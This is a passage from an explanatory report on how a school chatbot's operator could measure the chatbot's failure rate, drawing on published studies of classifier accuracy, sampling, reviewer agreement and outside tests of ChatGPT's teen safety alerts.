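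The Ash researchers had to make this trade-off. They ran a language model over each conversation four times and scored the conversation by the number of runs that flagged it. In September 2025, clinicians checked the 276 conversations that at least one run had flagged and the classifier had missed, and found no sign of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 231 of them. The clinicians couldn't keep up with that many reviews, so for December the researchers required flags from at least three of the four runs. That rule would still have caught all three September conversations in which the chatbot had failed to offer crisis resources.

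### Accuracy on real conversations

The Ash study also provides one of the few measurements on a random sample of real chats. Clinicians read 600 conversations without knowing how the software had labelled them and found signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The language model, whose flags counted only when three of four runs agreed, had flagged all six and five of the other 594. Its recall was therefore 100%, its false-alarm rate 0.8% and its precision 54.5%.

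With only six cases, the true recall could be as low as 54%. The users had agreed to share their data for research and may differ from those who hadn't. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The result also concerns what users disclosed, which is usually easier to detect than a missing or misleading reply.

Its precision would be lower at the school because failures are rarer there. Signs of risk appeared in 1% of the sampled Ash conversations, ten times the school's failure rate. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, the school would get about 1,510 false alarms for 180 failures, a precision of roughly 11%.

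### Young people's writing

Taggers have done much worse on young people's chats. Yu and colleagues collected 344 conversations from 15 people aged 13 to 21 and split them into single exchanges. Their test set contains 797 of these exchanges and 2,124 synthetic ones. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from their published recall and precision. Where they tested a tagger with both its own categories and theirs, the table gives the result for the researchers' categories.

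| Tagger | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation API | 4.6% | 0.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8.3% | 1.2% |
| Perspective | 23.0% | 17.3% |
| WildGuard | 44.0% | 9.6% |
| Aegis | 66.3% | 22.6% |
| YouthSafe | 88.7% | 21.0% |

The general-purpose taggers often missed manipulation, poor advice and harm to a young person's development. YouthSafe, which the researchers trained on similar material, did much better at catching risks. Its precision was 88% on a test set in which 63% of the exchanges were risky. On the school's traffic, where failures are much rarer, the same tagger would catch about 160 failures and raise about 37,700 false alarms, for a precision of 0.4%. The school could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the tagger would then miss more failures.

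This comparison is rough because the researchers defined risk much more broadly than the school defined failure. They labelled 23% of the real exchanges risky, compared with 0.1% at the school. The test also used single exchanges, so it can't show how well any of these taggers would detect a failure that builds up over a conversation. Longer material is harder to study. For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), researchers showed parents and experts extracts from young people's chats because some of the full logs took up to 40 minutes to read.

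### Other languages

A system's accuracy in English is a poor guide to its accuracy in other languages. Sabadin and colleagues tested five systems, ranging from a keyword list to two recent multilingual language models built for moderation, in 11 languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than native speakers at telling harmful statements from harmless ones that looked similar. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages, but they still performed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with the Latin alphabet. The tests used hate speech rather than chatbot conversations, and two of the three researchers work for a company that sells safety software.

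*SingGuard* found a similar weakness with real toxic prompts that people had written in several languages. Qwen3Guard, a moderation model from Alibaba, had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 84% on parallel prompts in many languages but 52% on the real ones. Several systems had high precision on non-English text because they flagged very little of it, so an operator that checked only precision would have thought they were working well.

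Taggers can also wrongly flag dialects of English. Sabadin and colleagues cite research in which classifiers labelled tweets in African American English as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. At a school whose pupils write in a local dialect, the tagger could repeatedly flag some pupils for the way they normally talk.

The tests themselves are less reliable outside English. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of them use machine translation, which often loses expressions and cultural meanings that matter for safety. Its own test avoids translation and covers 13 language settings, with labels agreed by several AI models. People who spoke each language checked a sample and agreed with those labels 81.6% of the time. If the labels are uncertain, any accuracy figure based on them is uncertain too, so a difference of a few points between two taggers may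 mean very little.

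## How reviewers choose what to read and estimate what they have not read

The school chatbot's staff can read 953 exchanges a month from a log of 180,000. They currently read only the exchanges that the tagger flags, which is a quick way to find pupils who need help. But this doesn't tell them how often the chatbot fails, because they never read the failures that the tagger misses.

Staff could instead read a random sample of the log, a sample weighted towards risky conversations, or everything. The weighted sample in the table takes half its conversations from the riskiest tenth of the log, perhaps those late at night, where half of all failures are assumed to occur.

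| What staff read | Exchanges | Failures among them | What they can estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged exchanges | 953 | 54 | The tagger's precision |
| Random sample | 953 | 1 | Prevalence, very roughly |
| Weighted sample | 953 | 3 | Prevalence, after adjusting for the weights |
| Everything | 180,000 | 180 | Prevalence and the tagger's errors |

At a minute per exchange, reading everything would take 3,000 hours a month, or about 20 full-time employees. Reviewers could read a random sample instead, but it would contain very few failures. A sample of 953 exchanges would contain none about 39% of the time.

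### Reading what the tagger did not flag

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared an automatic check with complete human reading of conversations with a chatbot that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In 100 scripted test conversations, the check reported no failures, while human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. The check failed a conversation only if the chatbot stopped responding or broke a fixed rule. A language model had noted a suspected bug in 125 of a set of 220 conversations, but the check did not use those notes.

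An operator that reviewed only failed conversations would have had none to review. The gap may be smaller in ordinary use, because the scripts included unusually many complicated orders.

Lawyers face a similar problem when software selects which documents to examine for a lawsuit. One remedy is the elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the documents the software did not select. ACEDS, an association for specialists in electronic evidence, describes the test in *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*. An American court recommended the test in a case where the parties had searched by keyword, according to the law firm Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown*.

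For the school, the equivalent is a random sample of the 178,094 unflagged exchanges. The unflagged exchanges contain 72 failures, a rate of 0.04%, but staff can't estimate that rate by reading only flagged exchanges.

Another ACEDS article, *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, warns that sampling only the unread documents can misstate recall, because reviewers also reject some documents after reading them. The school's staff misjudge about five of the 54 failures they read, and another 54 failures are in the flags they don't open. They therefore need to sample the exchanges they read and rejected and the flags they didn't open, as well as the unflagged exchanges.

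The people checking a sample shouldn't know what the tagger decided. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (2024) notes that estimates of recall are valid only when they rest on independent judgements. A reviewer who knows an exchange wasn't flagged may skim it. The school could prevent this by mixing flagged and unflagged exchanges in one queue and hiding the tags.

### How large a sample must be

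Suppose a failure occurs in a share *p* of exchanges. A randomly chosen exchange has a 1 − *p* chance of being free of it, so the chance that *n* exchanges are all free of it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, this has to equal 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*). The first logarithm is about −3, and when *p* is small the second is about −*p*. The sample size is therefore:

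*n* ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

| Failure | Rate | Exchanges to read | Time at 953 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure in the log | 0.1% | 3,000 | 3 months |
| A failure among unflagged exchanges | 0.04% | 7,400 | 8 months |
| A type that occurs 20 times in 180,000 exchanges | 0.011% | 27,000 | Over 2 years |

By the end of two years, the operator would probably have replaced the model. If staff drew the last sample from a single month's log, about 25,000 exchanges would be enough, because each sound exchange they read leaves fewer unread exchanges that could be among the 20 cases. The formula also assumes that readers recognise every failure. If they recognise 90%, the first sample needs about 3,300 exchanges instead of 3,000.

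The same equation applies when staff find no failures. If they find none in *n* random exchanges, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*, an approximation medical researchers call the rule of three. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact limit as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is almost identical for large samples.

If reviewers found no failures in a sample of 3,000 exchanges, they would put the school's failure rate below 0.1%, which still allows for up to 180 failures in the month's log. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the search was whenever a study reports no cases. Reviewers who read only single exchanges, for example, could easily miss a chatbot gradually isolating a pupil.

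The limit is also much weaker for small groups. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug-safety specialists can apply the rule separately to a subgroup, such as one age band. If only 150 of the school's 3,000 sampled exchanges were in Polish and none of those 150 contained a failure, the failure rate in Polish could still be as high as 2%.

Reviewers need to read far more conversations to estimate a problem's rate precisely than to find one case of it. *How many to sample?*, a paper on monitoring animal welfare, calculates sample sizes for a problem that affects 1% of animals. Inspectors would need to check about 300 animals for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, but 29,799 to expect an upper 95% confidence limit of 1.1%.

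The school would have the same difficulty with its unflagged exchanges. If staff found three failures in a sample of 7,400, they would estimate 72 among all the unflagged exchanges, but the 95% range would run from about 15 to 210. Even if they knew that the flagged exchanges contained exactly 108 failures, the tagger's recall could be anywhere from 34% to 88%.

Meta's *Prevalence metric* explains how the company estimates the share of views on Facebook and Instagram that go to rule-breaking content. When violations are very rare, Meta publishes only an upper limit, such as 0.04% for terrorist propaganda. By the rule of three, a sample with no violations would need to contain about 7,500 views to support that limit.

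### Reading more of the risky conversations

Reviewers find more failures for the same effort when they weight the sample toward risky exchanges, but the operator has to correct for the weighting before estimating how common failures are. Suppose the school's staff read 3,000 exchanges, half of them from the riskiest tenth of the log.

| | Riskiest tenth | Rest of the log |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges in the log | 18,000 | 162,000 |
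| Failures in the log | 90 | 90 |
| Exchanges read | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Failures expected in the sample | 7.5 | 0.83 |
| Exchanges that each one read stands for | 12 | 108 |

Dividing the 8.3 failures by 3,000 would give a prevalence of 0.28%, nearly three times the true figure. Staff get the correct total, 90 + 90 = 180 failures, if they multiply each failure by the number of exchanges it represents.

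*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed version of this method, which Pinterest uses every day. The company weights each post by its number of views multiplied by its risk score plus a small constant, which gives even a post with a very low score some chance of selection. A language model then labels the sampled posts, and the calculation corrects for each post's chance of selection. If the risk scores become less accurate, the estimate usually becomes less precise but not biased.

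Finding more failures doesn't always improve the estimate. The school's weighted sample contains nearly three times as many failures as a random sample of 3,000, yet its estimate of prevalence is no more precise. Each failure found in the low-risk group adds 108 to the estimated total, and whether staff find none, one or two is largely luck. If they read 750 exchanges from the riskiest tenth and 2,250 from the rest, they would expect to find only five failures, but the variance of the estimate would be 20% lower. Dobi and colleagues similarly recommend giving risk scores only as much weight as needed to find enough violations.

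The correction works only if the operator knows each exchange's chance of selection. *RealCompanion* (2026), a test of how well models understand people over long conversations, used one set of messages sampled regardless of whether they required memory and another that software had selected because they did. It used only the first set to calculate rates for ordinary traffic. Similarly, if a school reviewed a random sample plus a few conversations that had worried teachers, it would have to keep the two groups separate when estimating rates.

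Operators can also check more of the tagger's decisions on subjects where it is less reliable. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) shows that this saves the most human reading when a model predicts people's ratings well on some subjects and badly on others. For example, the school might check fewer of the tagger's decisions about wrong dates and more of those about distress.

### Correcting the tagger's count

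An operator might hope to avoid most of this reading by calculating prevalence from the number of flags. The share of exchanges that the tagger flags has two parts, the failures it catches and the sound exchanges it flags by mistake:

flagged share = recall × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence)

Rearranging this gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for language models that judge text:

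prevalence = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

The school's tagger flags 1.059% of the log. With a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the estimated prevalence is (1.059% − 1%) ÷ (60% − 1%), or 0.1%, which is correct. But if the operator has mismeasured the false-alarm rate and it is really 1.05%, the same number of flags implies a prevalence of about 0.015%, or about 27 failures a month instead of 180. If the false-alarm rate were above 1.059%, the estimate would be negative.

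To measure a 1% false-alarm rate to within 0.05 percentage points, staff would need to label about 152,000 problem-free exchanges. That would mean reading most of the log, so correcting for false alarms would save them little reading.

The correction has also failed in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used it to estimate how often AI systems recommended products that weren't in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the researchers estimated one of the judge's error rates from only three human labels, and three of the four corrected results were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces such negative results with zero, although a zero produced this way doesn't mean there were no cases. Zhang and colleagues point out that the formula can't recover any of the 23 defects in the coffee chatbot, where the check flagged nothing.

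Even when failures aren't rare, the correction becomes unstable if a tagger's recall is only slightly higher than its false-alarm rate, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applied the correction to two experimental conditions and found that the difference between them could be anywhere from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points, so it couldn't establish which condition had the higher rate.

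Pinterest normally publishes its uncorrected figures and applies the correction once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. This works when false alarms are very rare. The school's false-alarm rate is 94% of its flagged share, so its uncorrected figure is useless and its corrected one is unreliable.

The school would do better to have people read random samples of both flagged and unflagged exchanges. If 5.7% of flags are real failures, the 1,906 flags contain 108. If 0.04% of the other 178,094 exchanges are failures, they contain another 72, and the total is 180. This calculation doesn't require the false-alarm rate. The estimate for the unflagged exchanges is still imprecise, but staff can see how imprecise it is and improve it by reading more.

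### OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often several rare kinds of conversation occur. The estimates cover conversations in which users' messages show signs of risk, whether or not ChatGPT replied well.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
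| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

In the first row, the figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and Çelebi (2025), in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*, converted the user figure into over a million people a week. The same calculation gives about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania.

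OpenAI warns that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can greatly change the results, and that its estimates "may change materially". It also says it has to accept some false alarms to achieve useful recall. But it doesn't give its recall or false-alarm rate, or say whether it corrected the figures for these errors.

Suppose, for illustration, that 0.15% was the uncorrected share of users that OpenAI's software flagged. The true share would then depend heavily on the software's error rates.

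| Assumed recall | Assumed false-alarm rate | Corrected share of users | People a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0.30% | 2.4 million |
| 80% | 0.05% | 0.13% | 1 million |
| 80% | 0.14% | 0.013% | 100,000 |

The estimate for psychosis and mania in messages is even less reliable. A tagger that wrongly flagged one message in 10,000 would produce a figure of 0.01% even if no user had shown signs of either. OpenAI's estimates are good evidence that it detects a large number of worrying conversations, but outsiders can't tell from them whether the true number is half or twice the estimate.

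### How well readers agree

All of these methods treat a human reader's judgement as correct, but readers often disagree. When OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to judge ChatGPT's replies in serious mental-health conversations, the clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. These figures measure agreement about the quality of replies, so they don't show how reliably anyone can identify suicidal users.

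High agreement can also be misleading when failures are rare. If two of the school's readers labelled every exchange as sound, they would agree 100% of the time and find nothing. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Zhang and colleagues had two readers independently label 80 of the coffee chatbot's conversations. The readers agreed on 90%, but chance alone would have produced 74% agreement, so kappa was only 0.61. One reader found defects in 15 conversations and the other in nine, with eight in common. In seven of the eight disagreements, one reader had missed a real defect. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a single reader's count is probably too low.

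A second reader therefore helps, and the overlap between two readers' findings can indicate how many failures both missed. Meta sometimes has two people label the same content and, if they disagree, asks a third to decide. Pinterest tests its language model against the majority vote of three people. But a majority vote can discard a real failure that only one reader noticed. For a possible case of self-harm, the school would do better to check on the pupil if even one reader is concerned.

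Readers also judge less independently if they can see the software's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the AI judge's verdict, which may have made people more likely to agree with it.

### A trial in which staff read every reply

Complete human review is possible when a chatbot has few users. In 2025 Dartmouth researchers published a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot. They recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders and gave 106 of them access to Therabot. For four weeks the app prompted these participants to use it every day, and they could keep using it for another four weeks without prompts.

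According to the National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, trained staff checked every reply after Therabot had sent it and contacted participants to correct any that were inappropriate. The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025) reported instead that staff reviewed the messages before participants saw them. The first account is more plausible, since staff who approved each reply in advance would have had little reason to contact people with corrections.

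*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau) reports in its summary that staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct the chatbot, Therabot, for example when it gave medical advice. It also reports that 95% of participants used Therabot and sent an average of 260 messages each. That makes about 26,000, or roughly one correction for every 2,000 messages.

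This failure rate is approximate because the interventions and the message count may cover slightly different periods, one correction could concern several replies, and nobody measured how many bad replies the staff overlooked. The 15 safety interventions were prompted by something a participant said, so they belong in the rate only if Therabot also responded badly.

If the staff had instead read a random sample of 3,000 replies, they would have had about a 20% chance of seeing none of the 13 that needed correcting. They would also have missed most of the participants who needed help. Michael Heinz, the trial's first author, said in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that the team had to be ready to intervene, "possibly right away", when someone was in danger. By July 2026, Therabot was in beta testing and several more trials were finishing or about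 to start, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). Its developers were still calling for clinicians to oversee such chatbots.

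## What share of failures the review finds

A failure in the school chatbot can escape review in four ways. It may be missing from the log, the tagger may not flag it, staff may not open it, or the person who opens it may judge it sound. The share that staff find is therefore a product of four rates:

share found = coverage × recall × share of flags read × share recognised

For the school this is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 24%.

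| Step | Rate | Failures remaining | Failures lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All failures in a month | | 200 | |
| Logged | 90% | 180 | 20 |
| Flagged | 60% | 108 | 72 |
| Read | 50% | 54 | 54 |
| Recognised | 90% | 49 | 5 |

Because losses add up across the steps, the review would miss about a third of failures even if all four rates were 90%.

### Which step to improve

Reading every flag would raise the number of failures found from 49 to 97. A perfect tagger would raise it only to 81, even though the tagger loses the most failures. Because the rates multiply, raising the lowest one to 100% helps most. The share of flags read can double, from 50% to 100%, whereas recall can rise by only two-thirds. Complete logging or perfect recognition would each add about five failures to the number found.

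Reading the other 953 flags at a minute each would take about 16 hours a month, or roughly 20 minutes for each additional failure found. It's much harder to estimate the effort needed to improve recall, since nobody knows in advance how much a new tagger will help.

The school could also find more failures with no extra reading if staff started with the flags that would pass the higher threshold in the earlier comparison, instead of reading a random half. If they read those 432 flags and then 521 of the remaining 1,474, they would open about 85 failures and recognise 76 of them, raising the share found from 24% to 38%. Switching to the lower threshold without adding readers would reduce the share found to 7%.

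An overall figure can also hide large differences between kinds of failure. Suppose half the school's failures are insults and half are omissions, like the reply that ignored the remark about next term. The tagger flags 90% of the insults and 30% of the omissions, and readers recognise every insult they open but only 80% of the omissions. These rates average to those in the table, but the review finds 41% of the insults and 11% of the omissions.

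If failures are five times as common in unlogged exchanges, as in the earlier example, the share found falls from 24% to 17%.

The operator of a real chatbot would know that its staff had found 49 failures, but not that there were 200 in total. Published studies can't give the total for a particular school, though they show how failures go unnoticed in other systems.

### Failures that users don't react to

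Users can point out failures themselves by complaining, correcting the chatbot or clicking thumbs-down. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) looked for such reactions in 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The users got free access in return for letting researchers publish their chats without identifying details.

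AI models did the tagging in two stages. In the first, three models labelled each turn with signals, 50 about the chatbot and 13 about the user, such as "factual error", "intent missed" and "user expresses frustration". In the second, a model read a short report of these signals, but not the conversation, and decided whether there had been a failure and whether the user had reacted to it. Claude Opus 4.6 made the final decisions.

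To test the method, Potts and Sudhof had Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each judge 10,000 conversations.

| What the models read in the second stage | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Signals only | 94% | 0.84 |
| Conversation only | 86% | 0.62 |
| Both | 91% | 0.77 |

These figures measure agreement between two models, so they don't show how often people would have agreed with either. The top row also overstates agreement because both models worked from the same report, which included the signals each had already tagged. Agreement was weaker when the models tagged individual signals, with a kappa of 0.49 for factual errors and 0.55 for replies that missed the user's intent.

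Opus 4.6 found a failure in 62,557 of the 100,000 conversations.

| User's reaction | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Visible: the user corrected the chatbot, complained or repeated the request | 7,632 | 12% |
| Mixed: the user reacted to some problems and missed others | 5,557 | 9% |
| Invisible: the user gave no sign of a problem | 49,368 | 79% |

Potts and Sudhof conclude that a monitoring system based on overt signs of failure would catch just 12% of failures. Their data suggest a higher figure, because users also reacted to something in the mixed conversations, and the visible and mixed cases together make up 21%.

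Conversation length matters more. In 63% of the sample the user sent only one message, so they had no later message in which to complain. Among longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible, which is the better guide to how often people react when they continue. But an operator has to deal with short conversations too, so the 21% is closer to the share of failures it could expect to learn about from users' replies.

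The most common type of invisible failure was the "walkaway", in which the user stops writing although the request seems unresolved. Walkaways are hard to judge from a transcript because someone who got what they needed would often stop writing too. Two other common types are easier to interpret. In a "confidence trap", the chatbot states something false with certainty and the user accepts it. In a "silent mismatch", the chatbot gives a plausible answer to a different question from the one the user asked.

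The judge's mistakes could also inflate the share of failures counted as invisible. A user's complaint is some evidence that the reply was bad, but the only evidence for an invisible failure is the model's rating. If Opus 4.6 was too strict, most of the replies it wrongly marked as failures would therefore be in the invisible group. The main finding would hold even if half of the 49,368 invisible failures were actually satisfactory replies, because 65% of the remaining failures would still be invisible.

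The sample also left out conversations that WildChat had labeled explicit or adversarial, and those in which the chatbot immediately refused. These exclusions probably removed many of the dangerous exchanges that operators most want to find. The results are therefore better evidence about bad answers to ordinary requests than about, for example, replies to someone in crisis.

WildChat's conversations came from GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, which are now old. To see whether the pattern still held, Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer the prompts from 2,000 single-message conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, which is good evidence that failures have become less common. They report that the vast majority of the remaining failures were invisible, but no user saw the new answers, so the rerun provides almost no evidence about how users respond to failures. One of the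 four models, Opus 4.6, also judged the answers.

Users also have to recognise a mistake before they can react to it. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where many users are experts and can run the code to see if it works. If the chatbot tells a pupil that Vesuvius erupted in AD 97 instead of AD 79, she has no similar way to notice the error, and she probably asked because she didn't know the date. Complaints are useful flags for the school, but few complaints in a month don't necessarily mean few failures.

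Failures can escape an operator's monitoring too. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classified 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents as silent, meaning neither monitoring nor evaluation software raised an alarm. Public records contain only incidents that somebody eventually discovered, so the silent share of all incidents is probably higher.

### What automated checks catch

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026), by an independent researcher, describes 22 incidents in one AI agent system that ran continuously and produced digests and analyses. A person discovered about 70% of them by reading the output as a user would and noticing that something was off, such as a digest that looked shallow. The system's 4,286 software tests and 827 rule checks had shown no problem during most of the incidents.

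In one case, the system turned the text of an error page into an analysis of a "platform crisis" that didn't exist. A test that checks whether a report arrived can't detect this, because the report arrives on time and is well written. Wu began spending 30 minutes a week looking at the product as a user, and for the next two months this caught more than the automated checks did.

Wu then tried to automate part of this reading. Five fixed rules, each based on a past incident, scan the text, and if one fires, a language model examines the text. The model has to quote the exact words it flags as wrong, or the software discards its evidence. In tests, the fixed rules caught all six examples of known problems and none of the four new ones. They raised no alarms during 12 days of live use, so Wu could not calculate their precision.

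The 70% comes from a single system, and the person who ran it also decided what counted as an incident. It is a share of the incidents that someone discovered, so it doesn't measure how many went unnoticed. Still, a weekly review takes little enough time that a school could do one too. At a minute each, a staff member could read 30 exchanges in half an hour. That is far too few to find a rare failure, but if a bad update were spoiling one reply in ten, the reviewer would have a 96% chance of seeing at least one spoiled reply.

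Automated checks do better when the right answer can be calculated. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, studied AI agents that gathered figures with tools and reported a total. One check added up the figures the tools returned and compared the sum with the agent's total. It caught 60% of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 sound runs. A statistical monitor trained on normal runs caught 54%, with a false-alarm rate of 17%. When Dubey repeated the test on 120 later runs, the arithmetic check caught 54% of failures, again without false alarms.

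Adding a second check, for whether the agent had used every required tool, raised the share of failures caught to 96% in the first test and 93% in the second. This check works only if the required tools are known in advance. The school could use it to check its chatbot's arithmetic in maths homework, but not to find conversations where the chatbot missed a hint of distress.

The two tests were also too small to show how many false alarms the check would raise in a busy chatbot. It raised none in their 127 combined sound runs, but that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 2.3%. At that rate, the school's traffic would produce more than 4,000 false alarms a month.

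### An outside test of ChatGPT's alerts

In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17. Parents who link their account to their child's can receive alerts about suicide, self-harm and, since September, eating disorders. An OpenAI executive quoted in Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* said that full-time employees review all flagged content before the company notifies a parent, and that the company aims to send the notification within an hour of the prompt. A parent therefore receives an alert only if the tagger flags the content, the reviewer decides it warrants an alert and the notification system sends it.

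The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (7 October 2026) tested this process from the outside. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, an American group that assesses media and technology for families. Its testers created more than a dozen new accounts for invented teenagers and linked each one to a parent account. They wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. None of the parent accounts received an alert.

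The institute did receive four alerts during several weeks of broader testing. Before the launch, testers used one account to send 541 prompts that psychiatrists had judged serious enough to need a crisis resource, such as a hotline number. Two alerts followed, one three hours and the other three days after the first serious disclosure. After the launch, testers sent 251 such prompts from another account, which also led to two alerts, both within an hour of testing on the topic.

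The important measure is whether a parent hears about a crisis in time to help. A three-day delay is a failure, and so is an hour-long conversation about suicide that produces no alert, provided the alerts were switched on. Dividing four alerts by 792 prompts would give a misleading figure for recall, since parents wouldn't expect a separate alert for every message.

OpenAI disputes that they were. In a statement quoted in KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, a spokesman said the link between two accounts takes several hours to activate and the testers "didn't wait long enough". OpenAI told the institute the delay is about three hours. According to Engadget, it also said a technical problem may have delayed some messages.

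The Youth AI Safety Institute checked its records and found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stands by its conclusion but doesn't say how many accounts were in each group, which determines how strong the evidence is. If six accounts had been linked for long enough and none produced an alert, that would still be compatible with an alert rate of up to 39%. That rate would be poor for a safety feature, but better than the total failure the test seems to show.

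The institute also suggests that alerts depend on an account's history of sensitive conversations, because only accounts that had been tested with such conversations for weeks produced any. This is possible, but those accounts were also paid and had been linked for much longer, while the new accounts were free.

To test crisis referrals, psychiatrists chose 201 prompts that warranted a crisis resource, and the testers sent them before and after the launch. This evidence doesn't depend on account linking.

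| Reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

After the launch, 26% of these replies offered no hotline, professional or other medical resource. For prompts about suicide and self-harm, the figure was 12%, the same as before the launch. The institute considered much of the advice clinically sound, which means many of these failures were omissions in otherwise decent replies. The change between the two periods is harder to interpret because OpenAI may have updated the underlying model in the meantime. The institute also didn't measure how well its reviewers agreed.

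The tester has financial ties to the company it tested. The institute's funders include the OpenAI Foundation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026), and Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose services it evaluates, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). Despite these ties, the institute gave the product its worst rating, "Unacceptable Risk". Common Sense Media also has a reason to be strict, because it sponsored a California law with requirements for parental alerts and crisis referrals. OpenAI reviewed a draft for factual accuracy but had no say over the findings.

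An outside test like this can't show where the process failed. The tagger may have missed the messages, an employee may have dismissed them, or the alerts may have had no recipient because the accounts weren't yet linked. OpenAI could presumably find out by looking up the test accounts in its records.

### Planting failures

The institute knew what its testers had written, so it could see which conversations produced no alert. An operator can test its own review process the same way, by planting failures in the log and counting how many its staff find.

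The school can't rely on its chatbot to fail on request, so staff would have to write both the pupil's message and the bad reply. Suppose they add 100 such exchanges to the month's log under invented pupil codes. At the rates in the running example, the tagger flags 60, staff open 30 and readers recognise 27 as failures. The operator can see how many each step missed, which it can't do with real failures.

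Planting failures also helps because real ones are rare. Staff would have to read about 100,000 random exchanges to find 100 real failures. With 100 planted ones, they can estimate the share found at 27%, with a 95% range of roughly 19% to 37%. This share covers only what happens after logging, so the operator has to multiply it by the 90% coverage to get the 24% calculated above.

Readers shouldn't know which exchanges are planted, or they will look harder at them. Someone who does know has to step in before the safeguarding lead tries to contact an invented pupil's family. The operator also has to remove the planted exchanges before it counts real failures or uses the log to repair the system.

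The biggest weakness is that people can only plant failures they have thought of. If staff write 100 blatant insults and the tagger flags 90, they will conclude that the review finds 36% of failures, even though it finds only 24% of the real ones. Dubey found a similar gap with the statistical monitors. They detected many of the planted failures, including most cases in which an agent had drifted from its goal. But they caught only one of three cases in which an agent had invented information unprompted, and they ranked natural failures no higher than sound runs. Three cases are too few for a reliable rate, but the result fits with Wu's rules, which caught only the problems they were written to catch.

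The operator can make planted failures more realistic by basing them on real ones. It should prefer failures that teachers or parents reported, since reusing the ones its tagger caught would make the tagger look better than it is. It should also spread some of the planted failures over several exchanges, to test whether staff notice failures that build up gradually.

### Comparing two searches

The operator can also search for failures twice to estimate how many real ones it missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way. They catch some, mark and release them, then make a second catch and see what share of it is marked.

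Suppose one team finds 50 failures in the school's log and another team, working separately, finds 40. Twenty failures are on both lists. The second team therefore found 20 of the first team's 50, or 40%. If it was equally good at finding all the others, its 40 failures are 40% of the total, which must be 100. As a formula:

estimated total = (found by first search × found by second search) ÷ found by both

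Together, the two teams found 70 different failures (50 + 40 − 20), or 70% of the estimated total, and neither found the remaining 30 or so.

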